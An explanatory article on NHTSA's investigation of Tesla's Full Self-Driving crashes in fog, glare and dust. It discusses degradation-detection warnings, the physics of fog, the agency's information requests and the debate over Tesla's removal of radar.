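NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this analysis, lists six more crashes that may be related.

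Press reports give different injury figures because NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person, without explaining the difference. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions two injury crashes, while Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in...* mentions one injury. NHTSA's table also lists one death, so the number of people killed or injured is the same as in 2024, although the number of crashes has more than doubled.

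Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is not enough information to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in fog, dust or glare with FSD on. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them as a result.

### Warnings that came too late

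Tesla's "degradation detection" software is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images unreliable and warn the driver early enough to take over. Tesla introduced it through a software update when the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026, it narrowed this to a failure to detect the poor visibility and warn the driver. A camera cannot record a vehicle completely hidden by thick fog, but a timely warning could still prevent a crash because FSD requires a driver who can slow down or take over. A recall might therefore require only new software, not an additional sensor.

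In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with the same problem, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording leaves it unclear whether this happened in all nine crashes. Reuters reports that it happened in "many" of them.

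NHTSA's investigation documents do not give the cars' speeds or the warning times, but the warning a driver needs can be estimated. If a driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers 58 metres before braking and another 60 metres during hard braking. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least about four seconds before the car would reach it.

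Tesla began to develop its update the day after it reported the fatal crash, seven months after the crash happened. This timing is consistent with the closing document of the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in which NHTSA refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. NHTSA writes that, by Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. That could mean preventing the crashes or only giving an earlier warning, but an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) says Tesla told regulators that the three crashes would not have occurred. By Tesla's account, the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is also concerned that the updated software still fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. In March 2026, the agency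 did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### Why detecting poor visibility is a separate task

An object detector outputs an empty list both when the road is clear and when fog completely hides a vehicle. Its confidence scores do not help distinguish the two cases, because it scores only the objects it detects. Separate software has to estimate how far ahead the cameras could detect a vehicle.

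In even fog, an object's contrast against its background falls with distance according to

C = C₀ × e^(−βZ)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, Z the distance and β a measure of the fog's density. In fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. The table applies this to a dark car with a brightness of 60 in front of pale fog with a brightness of 200. The last column gives the response of the 3 × 3 edge filter used for the Williston trailer, which would be 420 in clear air.

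| Distance | Contrast remaining | Filter response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 311 |
| 25 m | 47% | 198 |
| 50 m | 22% | 94 |
| 100 m | 5% | 21 |

In fog, the nearest lane markings remain easy to detect, so the car can steer normally. Fog mostly affects distant parts of the scene, which take up little of the image. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, all the road surface more than 50 metres ahead fits into a band 28 pixels tall. That band may be plain grey even on a clear day, because asphalt has little detail at that distance.

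At 65 mph the driver in the earlier example needs 118 metres to stop, but in this fog a vehicle 100 metres away has lost 95% of its contrast. Waiting for the detector to find a vehicle would be too late, so the software has to respond to the fog itself. If the detector could find vehicles only within 50 metres, the driver would have to travel at 36 mph or less to stop in time.

Glare from low sun can push one patch of pixels to maximum brightness while the rest of the picture stays sharp. A car can enter a dust cloud within a second or two. Electrek reports that condensation can also form inside the camera housing and that Tesla's software sometimes fails to detect it. NHTSA's documents on the nine crashes do not mention condensation.

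Training data can also teach a network to miss vehicles in fog. People who label images can outline only the vehicles they can see. If fog hides a vehicle completely, they label the road as empty, and training then rewards the network for detecting nothing. Engineers could correct such labels with radar recordings or with later images from the same drive, when the vehicle is close enough to see.

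Even accurate software would give many false warnings, because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving time, and the software gives a warning in 95% of the poor minutes and 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it would give 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones. Drivers might learn to ignore warnings that are wrong about two times out of three. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false ones, but the software would then miss more fog.

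### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the data needed to assess this trade-off. Two of Tesla's updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", seem to be classifiers for poor visibility. For both, NHTSA asks how many training images show fog, glare or dust, what threshold triggers a response, and how many correct and false detections the software produces. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

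NHTSA asks about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, also removing the chime. Tesla may have made the alert less intrusive because false warnings were frequent, but its reasons are not public. A driver looking away from the display could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also asks about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

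NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It therefore asked Tesla whether 15 public statements by the company and Elon Musk match what the system can do. In one, Tesla claimed that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

Several requests concern a technique that Tesla calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's closing document, Tesla said in April 2025 that the technique eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's readings before ordinary image processing compresses them. If a sensor records 4,096 brightness levels and the finished picture has 256, about 16 raw levels become one. Using the raw values could preserve a faint outline near the sun, but it could not recover detail where the sensor had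 reached its maximum, or contrast that fog had removed from the light.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis of situations in which radar detects what cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

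NHTSA has the document, however, so the agency's description of it is better evidence than the title. NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system and to design changes in degradation detection. The agency now wants the tests, data and internal messages behind the document, which could show whether and when Tesla measured a loss of safety from removing radar.

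Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case, and it does not settle the outcome. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

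Much of Tesla's answer may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of Tesla's first response. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla began building cars without forward radar in May 2021 and later switched off the radar in older cars. Musk gave two reasons in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that humans drive with their eyes and biological neural networks.

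Adding a sensor doesn't necessarily add noise. Suppose the camera's distance to a car typically has an error of 5 metres and the radar's an error of 1 metre, and the two errors are independent. If the software weights each measurement by one divided by its squared error, the combined error is

√(1 / (1/5² + 1/1²)) ≈ 0.98 m

which is slightly better than the radar alone. The result can be much worse if the software combines measurements of different objects. If the camera correctly places a car at 100 metres, but the radar echo comes from a bridge 60 metres away, the same weighting gives 62 metres and the car might brake for no reason. Musk's argument is therefore plausible for a radar that cannot separate a bridge from the road beneath it. It is weaker for one with enough resolution to do so.

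Musk accepted part of this objection. In private messages published by Electrek, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but claimed that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and reports that such radar is now common. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

Human drivers show that vision can be enough for driving in ordinary conditions. But people also crash in fog, and they can reduce the risk by slowing down when they notice they cannot see far. A camera-only car can do the same only if it reliably detects when its cameras' view is degraded. Jalopnik also asks why a car should be limited to human senses if other sensors can measure more.

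Each sensor also adds to a car's cost because it requires more parts and wiring. Newsday describes lidar as a more expensive method that Musk has dismissed as unnecessary, but his quoted reasons for removing radar concern performance rather than price.

The Truth About Cars' *Safety Groups Downgrade Tesla Models for Dumping Radar* (2021) reports that when Tesla removed radar, it increased the following distance of its cruise control and limited automatic steering to 75 mph, restrictions it called temporary. NHTSA began listing 2021 cars with and without radar separately. The article gives no crash figures, so the safety groups' lower ratings do not show that the cars crashed more often without radar.

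### What radar and lidar could have added

Radar works well in fog and dust. Modern car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while a fog droplet is typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so fog scatters radar waves far less than it scatters visible light. Glare does not affect radar. If the vehicles that FSD missed were moving in the same direction as the Tesla, they were the kind of target that car radar detects best.

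The investigation documents do not show whether those vehicles were moving. Radar systems are less likely to respond to a stopped vehicle because their software often gives little weight to stationary objects. The cars in the two fatal trailer crashes in Florida had radar but did not brake. A pedestrian also reflects radar waves much more weakly than a car does. It is therefore uncertain whether the older Tesla radar would have prevented the death in Rimrock.

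Fog weakens lidar signals, although Jalopnik states that these conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. A lidar pulse is light and has to cross the fog twice. In the fog from the table, about 5% of the usual signal from an object 50 metres away would return, and nearby droplets would also produce echoes. Lidar would be more useful against glare, because it supplies its own light and can filter out most other wavelengths.

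Combining a camera with lidar does not guarantee detection either. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues computed a shape that neither sensor's network would detect, then 3D-printed it. Changing an object's shape alters both its image and the lidar points it reflects. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different types of object and methods of combining the sensors. In a simulator, a car using an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time. The attack was deliberate, but it shows that the two sensors' failures are not always independent.

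A second type of sensor could also help the software detect when the cameras are degraded. If radar repeatedly tracks a moving vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras do not detect it, the cameras may be degraded, and the software could warn the driver. A false echo could cause the same disagreement, so the software would still need a threshold for issuing the warning. Tesla could test this on older cars that still have radar by recording both sensors in fog, dust and low sun, without letting the radar control the car. The recordings would show how often radar found a vehicle that the cameras missed, and how often it raised a false alarm.
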